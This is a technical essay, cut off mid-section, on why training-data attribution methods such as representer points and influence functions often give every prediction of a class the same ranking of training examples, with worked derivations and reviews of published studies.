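# Class-level and instance-level explanations of neural predictions: why one ranking of training examples can mislead

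## Training examples as explanations of a class and of one prediction

Training data attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by pointing to the data the model learned from. They score each training example for its part in the prediction, and users normally look only at the few examples with the highest scores. Someone who wants to know why a network labelled a photograph "cat" might get back five photographs of cats from the training set. The more common explanation methods point to pixels or words in the input instead.

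Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, to deep learning. They wanted to explain why a system made a particular prediction, and they looked for the answer in the training data because a model's parameters come from it. In 2021 Sui, Wu and Sanner, in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, reported a problem with representer points, a related method. They took four test photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, that a network had put in the same class. The method returned the same three training images in the same order for all four. Sui and colleagues called such output a class-level rather than an instance-level explanation.

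### What a classifier computes

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed set of classes. In a neural network, the layers before the final one turn the input into a vector of numbers, f, called the last-layer features. The final layer is linear and multiplies f by a matrix of weights, W, to produce the class scores, one number for each class.

s = W f

Each class has its own row of weights in W, and its score is a weighted sum of the features, the dot product of that row with f. The score is high when the features point in the same direction as the row. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, split a network in the same way and point out that the first stage can be arbitrarily deep.

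The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one. Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts "cat".

Each training example has a label, and the loss measures how far the network's prediction is from that label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class. For this photograph, the loss is about 0.41 if the label is "cat" and about 2.41 if it is "frog", whether or not the label is correct.

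The residual, r, is more detailed than the loss. It is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the target, which has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. In the example, the residual is (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09) with the label "cat" and (0.67, 0.24, −0.91) with the label "frog". The second is much larger, as expected when the network fits an example badly.

The gradient of the loss is the list of its rates of change with respect to every parameter, and each training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. In the final layer, the gradient for the row of weights that belongs to class c is the c-th entry of the residual times the feature vector f. Each training example therefore changes the row by a multiple of its own features, in proportion to that entry of the residual. A step on the cat photograph with its correct label moves the "cat" row towards f and the other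 two rows away from it. Koh and Liang derive the two-class version, in which the gradient is the input scaled by the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. An example's gradient is close to zero when the network already fits it almost perfectly and large when the network fits it badly, whatever the example depicts.

### The table of scores

Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, set out the definition on which the field has concentrated. Take training example i out of the training set, train the model again, and compare the losses on a test input t:

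τ(t, i) = (loss on t without i) − (loss on t with i)

A positive score means the model does worse on t when trained without i, so i helped. Computing the scores exactly would take one retraining per training example, which is infeasible for a large network, so most of the research has gone into approximations that need less computation. Nguyen and colleagues also report a criticism from within the field that removing a single example from a modern training run often has no statistically significant effect. The definition is still useful because it specifies what the approximations are meant to estimate.

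The scores form a table with one row per test input and one column per training example. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images, so its full table has 500 million cells. The explanation of one prediction is a top-k list, which contains the k highest entries in that input's row in sorted order, with k often as small as three or five. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, describe the case of k = 1, where the explanation is the single training example most relevant to the test input. A user can read it roughly as saying that the image is a cat because a similar training image was also a cat.

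The loss used to score training examples needs a label, which can be either the true label or the predicted one when a test image is misclassified. Nguyen and colleagues use the true label, so a high score marks a training example that pushed the model towards the right answer, and the examples that contributed to the error are at the bottom of the ranking. Hanawa and colleagues use the predicted label, which puts the examples that supported the error at the top. Anyone comparing rankings across methods therefore has to check which label each one uses. The predicted label is the natural choice for class-level and instance-level explanations, because they explain what the model did.

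### Global, class-level and instance-level lists

We can use the table to grade explanations by what the top-k list depends on. A global list does not depend on the test input, so every row of the table has the same order and the method returns the same few training examples for a cat, a truck and a frog. A class-level list depends only on the test input's predicted class, so all inputs the model labels "cat" share one list and all inputs it labels "truck" share another. An instance-level list changes between inputs of the same predicted class, in ways that follow how the model handles each input.

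An invented example shows the difference. The numbers stand for training images, and the fox is an error of the model.

| Test image | Predicted class | Global list | Class-level list | Instance-level list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | cat | 7, 31, 4 | 12, 9, 40 | 12, 55, 18 |
| Cat in snow | cat | 7, 31, 4 | 12, 9, 40 | 63, 9, 27 |
| Fox in snow | cat | 7, 31, 4 | 12, 9, 40 | 63, 71, 88 |
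| Dog on a sofa | dog | 7, 31, 4 | 25, 3, 58 | 25, 80, 16 |

The grades depend on the order of the scores, not their sizes. Suppose that every score in the table is the product of a positive number g(t), which depends on the test input, and a number h(i), which depends on the training example. Every row can then contain different scores, but sorting any row gives the order of h, because multiplying a whole row by a positive number does not change its order. Neither does adding a number to the whole row. A method's scores can therefore all depend on the test input while its ranking stays the same for every input. If h(i) differs between classes of test input but not within a class, the result is a class-level list.

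Many real methods are close to a product of this kind, though not exactly one. *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023) describes a broad group of attribution methods using a global and a local importance for each training sample. The local importance is based on a kernel, which measures the similarity between two inputs. When the global importance varies a lot across training samples and the local importance varies little, the global importance determines the ranking. In practice the distinction is a matter of degree, and Sui and colleagues describe explanations that are "nearly identical" within a class.

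An instance-level explanation must vary within a class, but this variation is far from sufficient. A program that draws three training images at random for each test image also produces lists that differ from one cat to the next. A second run would reveal the randomness by returning a different list for the same photograph. But if the program instead picked the three images using a number computed from the photograph's pixels, each photograph would have its own list, and the list would stay the same on every run while still having nothing to do with the model.

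The definition includes the clause about how the model handles each input because two predictions can share a training example by accident. In the invented table, the cat in snow and the fox in snow share training image 63. If image 63 is a cat in snow, and white background dominates the network's features for all three photographs, then the shared entry reflects something the network does. Checking whether the overlap is accidental requires examining the model, not just the lists, for instance by removing image 63 and seeing whether these two predictions change more than the prediction for the cat on the sofa.

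### Two questions about the same prediction

When grading training examples as explanations, people easily confuse the question "What does the model rely on for cats?" with "Why did the model label this image a cat?" The first is about a class, or more exactly the part of the model that produces one class score, and a good answer holds for many inputs. The second is about a single prediction. For a typical cat photograph, the two answers may well be the same, since the network labels it a cat for the same reasons that it labels most cats. The answers differ for unusual inputs and above all for errors, which are the predictions people most want explained.

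Yeh and colleagues describe a network that labelled a photograph of an antelope as a deer. If someone asks what the network relies on to recognize deer, clear photographs of deer are a correct answer. But they explain little about this error except that the antelope looked like a deer to the network, which anyone could have guessed from the label.

Yeh and colleagues found a more specific explanation, which a collection of typical deer would not have revealed. Their method separates training examples that raise a class score from those that lower it, which they call inhibitory. The most inhibitory examples for this photograph included many images of antelopes next to another animal, labelled as the other animal. From such images a network can learn that small antelopes beside something bigger count against the label "antelope". This suggests a cause for the error and a possible remedy, which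 is to change how pictures showing more than one animal are labelled.

The example needs some care, though, because Sui and colleagues later found that the same method returned a single list for four images. Suppose the network labels a second antelope correctly, and the method returns the same inhibitory images for it. The mislabelled antelopes would then be a fact about the class "antelope" as the network had learned it. That would be worth knowing and probably worth fixing, but it would not explain why the network got one antelope wrong and the other right, since the supposed cause would be present in both cases. To tell whether a finding is about the class or the image, we need to see what the method returns for other images.

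Hanawa and colleagues give a milder case, in which a network trained to sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and vehicles correctly classifies a cat as an animal. The method offers a training image of a frog as the reason. The frog belongs to the right class and may be an excellent representative of what the network has learned about animals in general, but most people will find it an odd reason for classifying this particular cat as an animal. Hanawa and colleagues concede that some users may accept the frog because they think of features that cats and frogs share, such as eyes, but argue that not every user can be expected to do so.

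### Explaining a class as an aim in itself

The question of which training examples explain a class also matters. People worked on it well before training data attribution was applied to neural networks, mostly as prototype selection, which means choosing a few real examples to represent a large collection.

In *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, Bien and Tibshirani (2011) say that their main purpose is to help specialists make sense of a data set, and that building a classifier is secondary. They draw a ball of fixed radius around each candidate prototype and choose the set of prototypes that minimises the sum of three terms: the number of examples not covered by a ball of their own class, the number of times a ball covers an example of another class, and a small penalty for each prototype. The problem splits into a separate problem for each class and uses no test input,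 so the output is a class-level explanation.

They applied the method to 7,291 images of handwritten digits from US postal codes. The prototypes for "7" included some written with a serif and some without, and left out those that looked too much like a "1". The data held roughly equal numbers of "0" and "1", but the method picked many more examples of "0" because people vary more in how they write it. Someone inspecting one digit at a time would have taken a long while to find these patterns in the classes.

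MMD-critic, the method of Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, adds a second list. Its prototypes show what most of the data looks like, and its "criticisms" are examples that the prototypes represent badly. Kim and colleagues wanted criticisms because people over-generalise from typical cases. The method measures the gap between the m prototypes, z, and the n data points, x, with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy. Its square has three terms, each built from a kernel k that measures similarity:

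MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(z, z′) − (2/mn) Σ k(z, x) + (1/n²) Σ k(x, x′)

The last term does not involve the prototypes, so only the other two affect the choice. The middle term favours prototypes close to the data, and the first penalises prototypes close to one another, which stops the method from picking ten near-copies of the most typical image. A greedy search adds one prototype at a time, choosing the one that lowers the total most. The method then picks criticisms from the places where the prototypes and the data differ most. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes running this search within a single class, so that the result summarises that class instead of the whole data set.

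*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports the prototypes and criticisms that MMD-critic selected for the aeroplane class in CIFAR. The prototypes were mostly passenger planes in the sky, and the criticisms were planes on a white background or of unusual shape. The survey infers that the sky is important for the class. This seems right as a description of the images, but it goes too far as a claim about what a network relies on, because MMD-critic compares images with one another and does not use a classifier unless its kernel comes from the network in question. Kim and colleagues list the use of model-dependent kernels to evaluate models as future work. Asking what cats look like in the data is similar to asking what the model relies on for cats, but the answers can differ because a network can ignore a feature that every training example shares.

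There is little evidence that prototypes and criticisms help people. In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, three participants each answered 21 questions, assigning a new image to one of two groups after seeing all the images in each group, only prototypes, prototypes with criticisms, or a small random sample. The task tested whether participants understood what each class was like, which suited the study's purpose, but not whether they understood why a model had treated a particular image as it did.

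Explanations made of pixels can also describe either a class or one prediction. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) presented a technique for each, using a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For class model visualisation, they started with a blank image and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the score of a chosen class, with a penalty to keep the pixel values small. This produced a synthetic picture of what the network responds to for that class. They maximised the raw class score instead of the softmax probability because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted a picture of one class only. For image-specific class saliency, they started with a real photograph and computed how strongly the class score would respond to a small change in each pixel. This produced a map of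 the pixels that matter for that class in that photograph.

Simonyan and colleagues write that the visualisation shows the network's stored notion of a class and "is not specific to any particular image", whereas the saliency map is. They also had some evidence that the maps varied with the image, because they used them to locate objects without any training on object positions. They took the object's colours from the pixels that the map rated highest and the background's colours from those it rated lowest, used a segmentation algorithm to separate the two across the photograph, and drew a box around the object it found. Their error rate in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, which did train on object positions. The boxes were not very precise, but a map that was the same for every photograph of a dog would have highlighted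 the same place wherever the dog stood.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" introduces saliency with a linear model, in which the class score is a fixed weighted sum of the pixels. The score's sensitivity to a pixel is that pixel's weight, which is the same for every image. The image-specific technique therefore returns only one map per class when applied to a linear model. In a deep network, the nonlinear layers make the map depend on the image. A technique designed to explain single inputs can thus produce a class-level explanation because of the model's form. This matters for training data attribution because the final layer of a deep classifier is linear, and several attribution methods work on that layer alone.

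### The mistaken inference

A class-level ranking can lead a reader to an unsupported conclusion about a single prediction. Suppose a network labels a fox as a cat, and a method returns training image 12 as the top example. Image 12 is a good photograph of a cat and does support the label "cat" for this input, so its score may be correct. The reader then concludes that image 12 is the reason for this prediction, or the source of this error. That does not follow, because image 12 heads the list for every input that the network labels a cat. Its rank cannot account for any difference between the fox and the cats, or between this fox and another that the network classified correctly.

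Model developers are the people most likely to draw this inference, and they have the most reason to care whether it is right. Nguyen and colleagues interviewed 10 practitioners and surveyed 31 model developers. They concluded that the main audience for training data attribution is developers, rather than the people who use finished models, and that debugging is a central use. A developer who traces the fox's misclassification to image 12 may delete or relabel a good photograph and leave in place the training images that did push foxes in snow towards "cat". Sui and colleagues similarly object that class-level output defeats the purpose of finding errors in individual predictions. A ranking that ignores the test input can still work well for other tasks, such as checking a whole training set for wrong labels.

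The mistake is hard to catch because a class-level list usually looks reasonable. The user sees three cats beside a photograph that the network has labelled a cat, correctly or not. They cannot tell that the same three would appear beside the next thousand photographs with that label, because an explanation of one prediction displays only one row of the table. The repetition shows only when somebody compares several rows. Sui and colleagues noticed it by setting four test images side by side.

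## How representer points give every member of a class the same list

The repetition that Sui and colleagues noticed follows from how the representer point method splits a class score among training examples. Yeh and colleagues showed that, under one condition on training, each row of final-layer weights is a weighted sum of the training examples' features. Each class score is therefore a sum with one term per training example, and the examples with the largest terms are the representer points.

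### A class score as a sum over training examples

The condition is an L2 penalty on the final layer. Training minimises the average loss plus λ times the sum of the squared entries of W, where λ is a small positive number, so the penalty pulls the weights towards zero. Many engineers add this penalty anyway, usually called weight decay, to prevent overfitting.

Suppose training has come to rest at a stationary point, where the gradient of this total is zero. The gradient for w_c, the row of weights that belongs to class c, has two parts. Training example i contributes its residual for the class, r_ic, times its features, f_i. The penalty contributes 2λ w_c. With n training examples, and the sum running over all of them, this gives:

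(1/n) Σ r_ic f_i + 2λ w_c = 0

Solving for the row of weights gives:

w_c = Σ α_ic f_i, where α_ic = −r_ic / (2λn)

The training examples push the row away from zero and the penalty pulls it back, and at rest the two balance. Without the penalty, the pushes would simply cancel out and the equation would tell us nothing about w_c. Taking the dot product of this row with f_t, the features of a test input t, gives its score for class c:

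s_c(t) = Σ α_ic (f_i · f_t)

Each term is the representer value of one training example, which is a weight times a feature similarity. The result holds at any stationary point, even a poor one, but training must reach that point quite precisely. Ordinary training only gets near one, so Yeh and colleagues finish with a more precise optimiser, which they can run on the final layer alone.

In the earlier example, the network gave a photograph probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for frog. With 50,000 training examples and λ = 0.001, the divisor 2λn is 100. If the photograph is in the training set with the label "cat", its weights are 0.0033 for cat, −0.0024 for dog and −0.0009 for frog. It then raises the cat score of any test input with similar features and lowers the other two scores. If it had the wrong label "frog", its frog weight would be 0.0091, nearly three times its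 cat weight under the label "cat", because the network fits the wrong label much worse.

After training, each training example has one weight per class, α_ic, which is the same for every prediction. The test input enters only through the similarity f_i · f_t. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, considers it a drawback that the method depends only on the final-layer representation, whereas influence functions use the entire model. Two photographs that look quite different must get the same list if their final-layer features are the same.

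### Refitting the last layer of a trained model

People usually want to explain a network that has already been trained, possibly without the penalty. Retraining it with the penalty could produce a network that behaves differently, and explanations of that network wouldn't apply to the original. Yeh and colleagues therefore keep the features fixed and refit only the final layer, with the penalty, using the trained network's output probabilities as targets instead of the labels. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, a standard image network, the procedure took less than a minute, and the refitted outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the originals on both training and test images.

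The change of targets also changes what the weights mean. The residual is now the refitted probability minus the original one, so:

α_ic = (original probability − refitted probability) / (2λn)

The label no longer appears in the formula and affects the weight only through what the original network learned from it. A training example gets a large positive weight when the refitted layer's probability is furthest below the original network's. This is an odd measure of importance because it measures the error in copying the network, but the terms must still add up to the refitted score.

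Sui and colleagues object that the explanation describes the refitted model rather than the original. They also found that the explanation changes with the strength of the penalty, λ. For one test image, the top training image was number 4622 with λ = 0.00001, number 1499 with λ = 0.0001, and number 4275 with both 0.01 and 0.1. Yet at all four strengths, the refitted model's predictions had a correlation of 0.999 with the original predictions. A close match between the sum and the prediction is therefore weak evidence that the individual terms are correct.

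*Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* proves that different sets of weights on the training examples can produce exactly the same function. If a network has 512 last-layer features and 50,000 training images, the weights for one class can change in at least 49,488 independent directions without altering the score of any input. The formula for α selects one of these possible sets of weights.

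### When two training examples can change places

For a given class, a training example's weight and features combine into one fixed vector, u_i = α_i f_i (class index omitted from here on). The representer value is then u_i · f_t.

Let m be the average feature vector of the test inputs that the network assigns to the class. The features of any one of them are f_t = m + d_t, where d_t is its deviation from the class mean. The lead of training example i over training example j is:

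(u_i − u_j) · f_t = (u_i − u_j) · m + (u_i − u_j) · d_t

The first part, the gap on the class mean, is the same for every member of the class. If i is ahead of j on the class mean, j can rank above i only for an input whose deviation outweighs that gap. Even a large deviation won't affect their order unless it points in a direction that separates u_i from u_j.

An invented example with two features shows how a training point that perfectly matches a test input can rank below another training point. The example has three training points, A, B and C, and two test inputs. One test input has the same features as B, and the other has the same features as C.

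| Training point | Weight α | Features f | Score for the input at B | Score for the input at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | (1, 0) | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.097 | 0.065 |
| C | 0.1 | (0.9, −0.4) | 0.065 | 0.097 |

A ranks first in both lists with a score of 0.54, while the training example that exactly matches the test input scores 0.097. At the mean of the two test inputs, (0.9, 0), A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.081, a gap of 0.459. For the input at B, the deviation of 0.4 in the second feature narrows this gap by only 0.016. That feature would have to reach about 11.5 before B overtook A. B and C tie at the class mean, so even a tiny deviation from it determines their order, and they swap places between the two lists. A user who sees only the top example therefore gets a class-level explanation. The order of the second and third examples adds a little information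 about the input.

A would still rank first with a smaller weight. Its similarity to the input at B is 0.9 and B's is 0.97, so A ranks first for that input with any weight above 0.108. That is only about eight per cent more than B's weight, even though B matches the input perfectly. The decomposition is still exact, since the three scores for either input add up to its class score of 0.702.

The argument extends to any method whose scores have the form u_i · v_t, where u_i depends only on the training example and v_t only on the test input. If one test input's v_t is a positive multiple of another's, its scores are the same multiple of the other's, so both inputs get the same ranking of training examples. For representer points, v_t is the feature vector, so only its direction affects the ranking. Two photographs whose feature vectors point the same way but differ in length can have very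 different class scores and prediction confidence and still get identical lists. Influence functions also produce scores of this form, with a gradient in place of the feature vector.

*Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* gives some reason to think that the form u_i · v_t is hard to avoid. It sets out five conditions and proves that the only scores to meet them all are a fixed weight for each training example times a positive-definite kernel, α_i K(x_i, x_t). Such a kernel is a dot product of two feature vectors, so these scores also have the form u_i · v_t. Some of the conditions are easy to accept, such as that the score must change continuously with the test input, and that a training example with no effect on its own prediction must have none on any other. I find it harder to motivate the condition that, for any closed chain of training examples, the product of the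 scores from each one to the next must be the same in both directions.

Rankings can still vary, because the proof sets no limit on how much the similarities vary. But under its conditions, the only ways to get more varied lists are to choose a different kernel or make the weights more even.

### Why the weights can differ so much

Whether real lists repeat depends on how unequal the fixed vectors are and how alike the features are within a class. For training on hard labels (targets of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others), a rough calculation suggests that the weights, at least, will often be very unequal.

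With hard labels, an example's weight for its own class is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives that class. When the network is confident, this weight shrinks exponentially with the margin, which is the class score minus its rival's score. Suppose two training examples have feature vectors in the same direction, but one vector is 10 per cent shorter, so its margin is 9 instead of 10. Its similarity to every test input is 10 per cent lower, but its weight is about 2.7 times as large, so it ranks higher for every input of the class.

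The class members that the model fits least well therefore tend to come first in the class's list. Yeh and colleagues explain some models by refitting on the network's own outputs, which changes the weights, so the calculation does not carry over directly to those models.

### How alike the features within a class are

In many networks, training itself removes most of the variation within a class. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when engineers go on training a network after it has stopped making errors on the training set. They trained three types of network on seven image data sets and found the same pattern, which they call neural collapse. It has four parts:

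- The features of all training examples in a class converge to the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
- Each row of final-layer weights lines up with the mean of its class.
- The network ends up choosing whichever class has the nearest mean.

The first part matters most for representer points. If a test input's features also equaled the class mean, its deviation d_t would be zero, and every such input would get the same ranking. Under complete collapse, all training examples of the class would tie in that ranking, because they would have the same features and therefore the same probabilities and, with hard labels, the same weights. In practice, small differences that training had not yet removed would determine their order.

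Real networks collapse only partially. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes collapse as a matter of degree that begins before the training error reaches zero. The more serious limitation is that Papyan and colleagues measured the shrinking variation on training images, whereas an explanation usually concerns a new input. They also found that the network's decisions on test images came to match the nearest-mean rule, but a test image can be closest to one class mean and still be some distance from it.

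In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) divided the variance of features within classes by the variance between class means, and tracked this ratio over 80,000 training steps on five image data sets. The ratio usually fell close to zero on the training images, but it did not become negligible on the test images in any setting.

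Grouping test inputs by their true class puts misclassified inputs in the wrong group, which inflates the variance. Class-level explanations also depend on the predicted class, not the true one. Hui and colleagues also used an algorithm to cluster the test features without the labels. The variance around those clusters was smaller but did not vanish. They also found that test variance fell as the training set grew from 12,500 to 50,000 images, so lists may repeat more in networks trained on more data, other things being equal.

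Collapse therefore cannot by itself explain why different test images get identical lists, because the features of those images still differ. The ranking stays the same only where the gaps between training examples are large enough to outweigh those differences. Representer points also use the raw features, without subtracting the overall mean. Image networks often have features that are never negative, so the overall mean can be a long vector, which adds a large shared part to every similarity. The variance ratio leaves out this shared part, so it may make test inputs look more different than they are for ranking.

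How much detail the features keep also depends on the classes. Hui and colleagues consider a network that learns only to tell animals from objects. If its features collapsed completely on test inputs, every image would map to one of two points, and no later classifier could use those features to tell a cat from a horse. A ranking based on them also could not favour a training image of a cat over one of a frog as the explanation for a cat. Hanawa and colleagues' frog came from a network trained on nearly the same task. However, complete collapse on test inputs is a limiting case that Hui and colleagues did not observe.

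### Why the supporting examples carry the predicted label

Representer points can also restrict a list to one class before any comparison of features. Under hard labels, the weight of training example i for class c is:

α_ic = (1 − p_ic) / (2λn) if its label is c, and −p_ic / (2λn) if it is not

Here p_ic is the probability the network assigns to class c for that example. Since p_ic lies between 0 and 1, the weight is positive for examples labeled c and negative for all others. If the features are never negative, the similarity f_i · f_t is never negative either, so it cannot reverse the sign. Every training example that raises the score of the predicted class must then have that class as its label.

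This holds for any test input, including one that the network gets wrong. If a network labels a fox as a cat, all the supporting examples will be images with the label "cat", however closely the fox resembles some training image of a fox. A list of only cats is therefore no evidence that the method has identified why the network chose "cat" for this photograph. For the same reason, we can learn only a limited amount from the identical class test, which checks whether explanations share the predicted class.

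The rule can fail after refitting on the network's own outputs, because the weight then depends on whether the refitted probability is above or below the original one. An image of a bird can have a positive weight for "cat" if the refitted layer gives "cat" slightly less probability than the original network did. This may explain a result in *Data-centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu, 2024), where representer points returned an image from outside the predicted class for a test image that the network had misclassified with low confidence. Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu interpret the mismatch as a useful sign that the prediction was doubtful, but the refitting could equally have caused it, and one image is not enough evidence to tell.

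### Repeated lists in practice

The first published sign of repetition is in Yeh and colleagues' study of antelopes. Their network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. All 12 had the same four training images among their most inhibitory examples, and Yeh and colleagues blamed the error on these four mislabelled antelopes. The agreement could instead come from the formula, which gives each of the four images a weight against "antelope" that is the same for every test image. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to check whether the four images also head the inhibitory lists of the 166 correctly classified antelopes.

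Sui and colleagues studied this repetition. Their network only had to tell cars from horses, and the four test images that shared the same top three training images were all cars. The researchers repeated the comparison with five penalty strengths from 0.001 to 10. At each strength, all four cars had the same top training image, but that image changed across strengths, from number 1499 to 4275, then 3112 and then 610. Tuning the penalty therefore changed the class-level explanation without making it more specific to each test image.

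They also chose three test images at random and printed the top four supporting and inhibitory examples for each. Two of the images had identical inhibitory lists and shared three of their four supporting examples, though in a different order. Two of the third image's supporting examples were inhibitory for the other two images, and two of its inhibitory examples supported both of them. The formula predicts this reversal if the third image belonged to the other class. With only two classes, an example's weight for one is the negative of its weight for the other, so the images that count most in favour of "car" tend to count most against "horse".

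The lists also repeated for text. Sui and colleagues trained a network to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and excluded training reviews that it misclassified, since those would have large gradients. All four positive test reviews with printed results received the same three training reviews in the same order. One of the test reviews praised a film's treatment of theological grace, and its explanation included a review of *Zombie Bloodbath*. Because the lists repeated even without the misclassified reviews, those reviews cannot be the whole cause.

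In a further check, they replaced one word in each of three training reviews with a near-synonym and generated explanations for the altered versions. Representer points never ranked the original review first. For two of the three, the top-ranked example was the same review of a spaghetti western. As in the three-point example, a nearly exact match ranked below a training example with a larger fixed term.

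Sui and colleagues trace the problem to the gradient of the loss on a single training example, which they call the "dominant term". It is proportional to the fixed vector u_i, and they say it suppresses the small differences between test inputs of one class. On the task with cars and horses, they found a strong positive correlation between an example's place in the ranking and its fixed term. They also report that, when they used representer points to look for wrong labels, ranking examples by weight alone selected the same examples as ranking them by weight times self-similarity.

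I think the diagnosis is right but incomplete. The ranking stays the same across test inputs when the fixed terms are unequal and the test inputs are alike. A large fixed term is not enough by itself. If all the u_i were equally large and scored the same on the class mean, the deviations would determine the order, as they do for B and C. A correlation between rank and fixed term does not show how much the unequal fixed terms and the similar test inputs each contribute.

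The evidence is also limited. The image examples are a few photographs from one binary task, on which the network reached 100 per cent test accuracy. Such an easy task may leave unusually little variation within each class. The reviews add a second kind of data, but classifying their sentiment is again a binary task.

Sarvmaili and colleagues later ran a much larger test on CIFAR-10, a set of house-number photographs and two sets of medical images. They compared representer points with influence functions and TracIn, a method based on dot products of gradients, restricting the last two to the final layer to save computation. They made 30 altered copies of each training image, by adding slight noise or flipping it, and checked whether an explanation of the copy would recover the original. With added noise, the three methods succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time. Their coverage, the number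 of different training examples in all the lists divided by the number of places, was between 10 and 50 per cent. At 10 per cent, each training example that appears at all fills ten places on average. The predicted class often dominated the lists, and inputs of the same class received similar sets of examples.

These results extend the finding well beyond two-class tasks, but they are not an independent replication. Ga Wu is an author of both papers, and each paper uses the repetition to argue for its own new method.

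## How influence scores let a few training examples lead many lists

Sarvmaili and colleagues found repeated lists with influence functions and TracIn, as well as with representer points. Influence functions and TracIn score a training example using its loss gradient. An example that the network fits badly has a large gradient, which can put it near the top of the list for inputs it has little in common with, including inputs of other classes.

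### From a small change of weight to a score

Under the leave-one-out definition, the influence of training example i on test input t is the change in the loss on t when i is removed from training. Koh and Liang replace the removal with a very small change in the example's weight. The parameters θ minimise the average training loss plus ε times the loss on example i. Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary training, and setting ε = −1/n removes the example, because each of the n examples has weight 1/n in the average.

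At the minimum, the gradient of this total is zero:

(gradient of the average loss at θ) + ε g_i = 0

Here g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i. When ε grows slightly, the second term grows by g_i per unit of ε, so the parameters must move until the first term has changed by the opposite amount. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures the curvature of the loss, and so how fast the first term changes as the parameters move. This gives:

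H (dθ/dε) = −g_i, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g_i

The test loss changes by its own gradient, g_t, times this movement. Setting ε to −1/n gives the estimated effect of removing the example:

(loss on t without i) − (loss on t with i) ≈ (1/n) g_t · H⁻¹ g_i

The factor 1/n does not affect the ranking because it is the same for every training example, so we can drop it and write the influence of i on t as g_t · H⁻¹ g_i. A positive value means that i is helpful for t. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because they measure the effect of adding weight to a training example.

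The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction, but neural networks rarely satisfy either condition. Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021), in *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*, note that the curvature is close to zero in the vast majority of directions and slightly negative in some. Researchers therefore usually add a small positive number, called damping, to the curvature in every direction before inverting the Hessian.

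TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the inversion. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes TracIn as dropping the curvature term. A training step of size η on example i moves the parameters by −η g_i, which lowers the loss on t by about η (g_t · g_i). TracIn adds up these products over copies of the model saved during training. With a single copy, it ranks training examples by the gradient product g_t · g_i.

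### Agreement of errors times similarity of features

In the final layer, the gradient for class c is the c-th entry of the residual times the features. Multiplying two such gradients and adding up over the classes gives a factorisation that Hanawa and colleagues derive for a linear classifier:

g_t · g_i = (r_t · r_i)(f_t · f_i)

The first factor measures how much the network's errors, or residuals, on the two examples agree. It can't be negative if both examples have the same label, because both residuals are then negative for that class and positive for all the others. The second factor is the feature similarity that representer points use.

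With two classes, the test residual r_t points in the same direction for every test input with the same predicted class, so it affects the size of the scores but not their order. The order depends on the training example's own residual times the feature similarity. With hard labels, this product is the representer value up to a constant, so influence scores and representer points return the same list on the same model.

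With three or more classes, a training example can support a prediction that differs from its label. Suppose the network gives a test photograph probabilities of 0.60 for cat, 0.02 for dog and 0.38 for frog. It gives a training image labeled "dog" probabilities of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.95, misclassifying it as a frog. The residuals are (−0.40, 0.02, 0.38) and (0.03, −0.98, 0.95), and their dot product is 0.33. For a training cat with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the dot product is only 0.06. Training on the dog lowers the frog score, which makes "cat" more probable for the test photograph. The effect is real, but a user who sees a dog at the top of the list for a cat would struggle to guess the reason.

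### What a long gradient does to the ranking

With two classes again, if the network gives a training example's label a probability of 0.99, the example's residual is (−0.01, 0.01), with a length of 0.014. If the probability is 0.10, the residual is (−0.90, 0.90), with a length of 1.27, 90 times that of the first. To rank higher, the well-fitted example must have a feature similarity to the test input more than 90 times as large as the other example's.

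Feature similarity can rarely offset such a difference. Suppose that all feature vectors have length 1 and that the well-fitted example matches the test input perfectly, with a cosine of 1. The badly fitted example still ranks higher whenever its cosine is above 0.011, so its feature vector can be up to 89.4 degrees from the test input's, which is almost a right angle.

The next table shows less extreme cases. All three training images are labeled "cat", and the network predicts "cat" with probability 0.9 for both test inputs. The first and second test inputs have the same features as the first and second training images, respectively.

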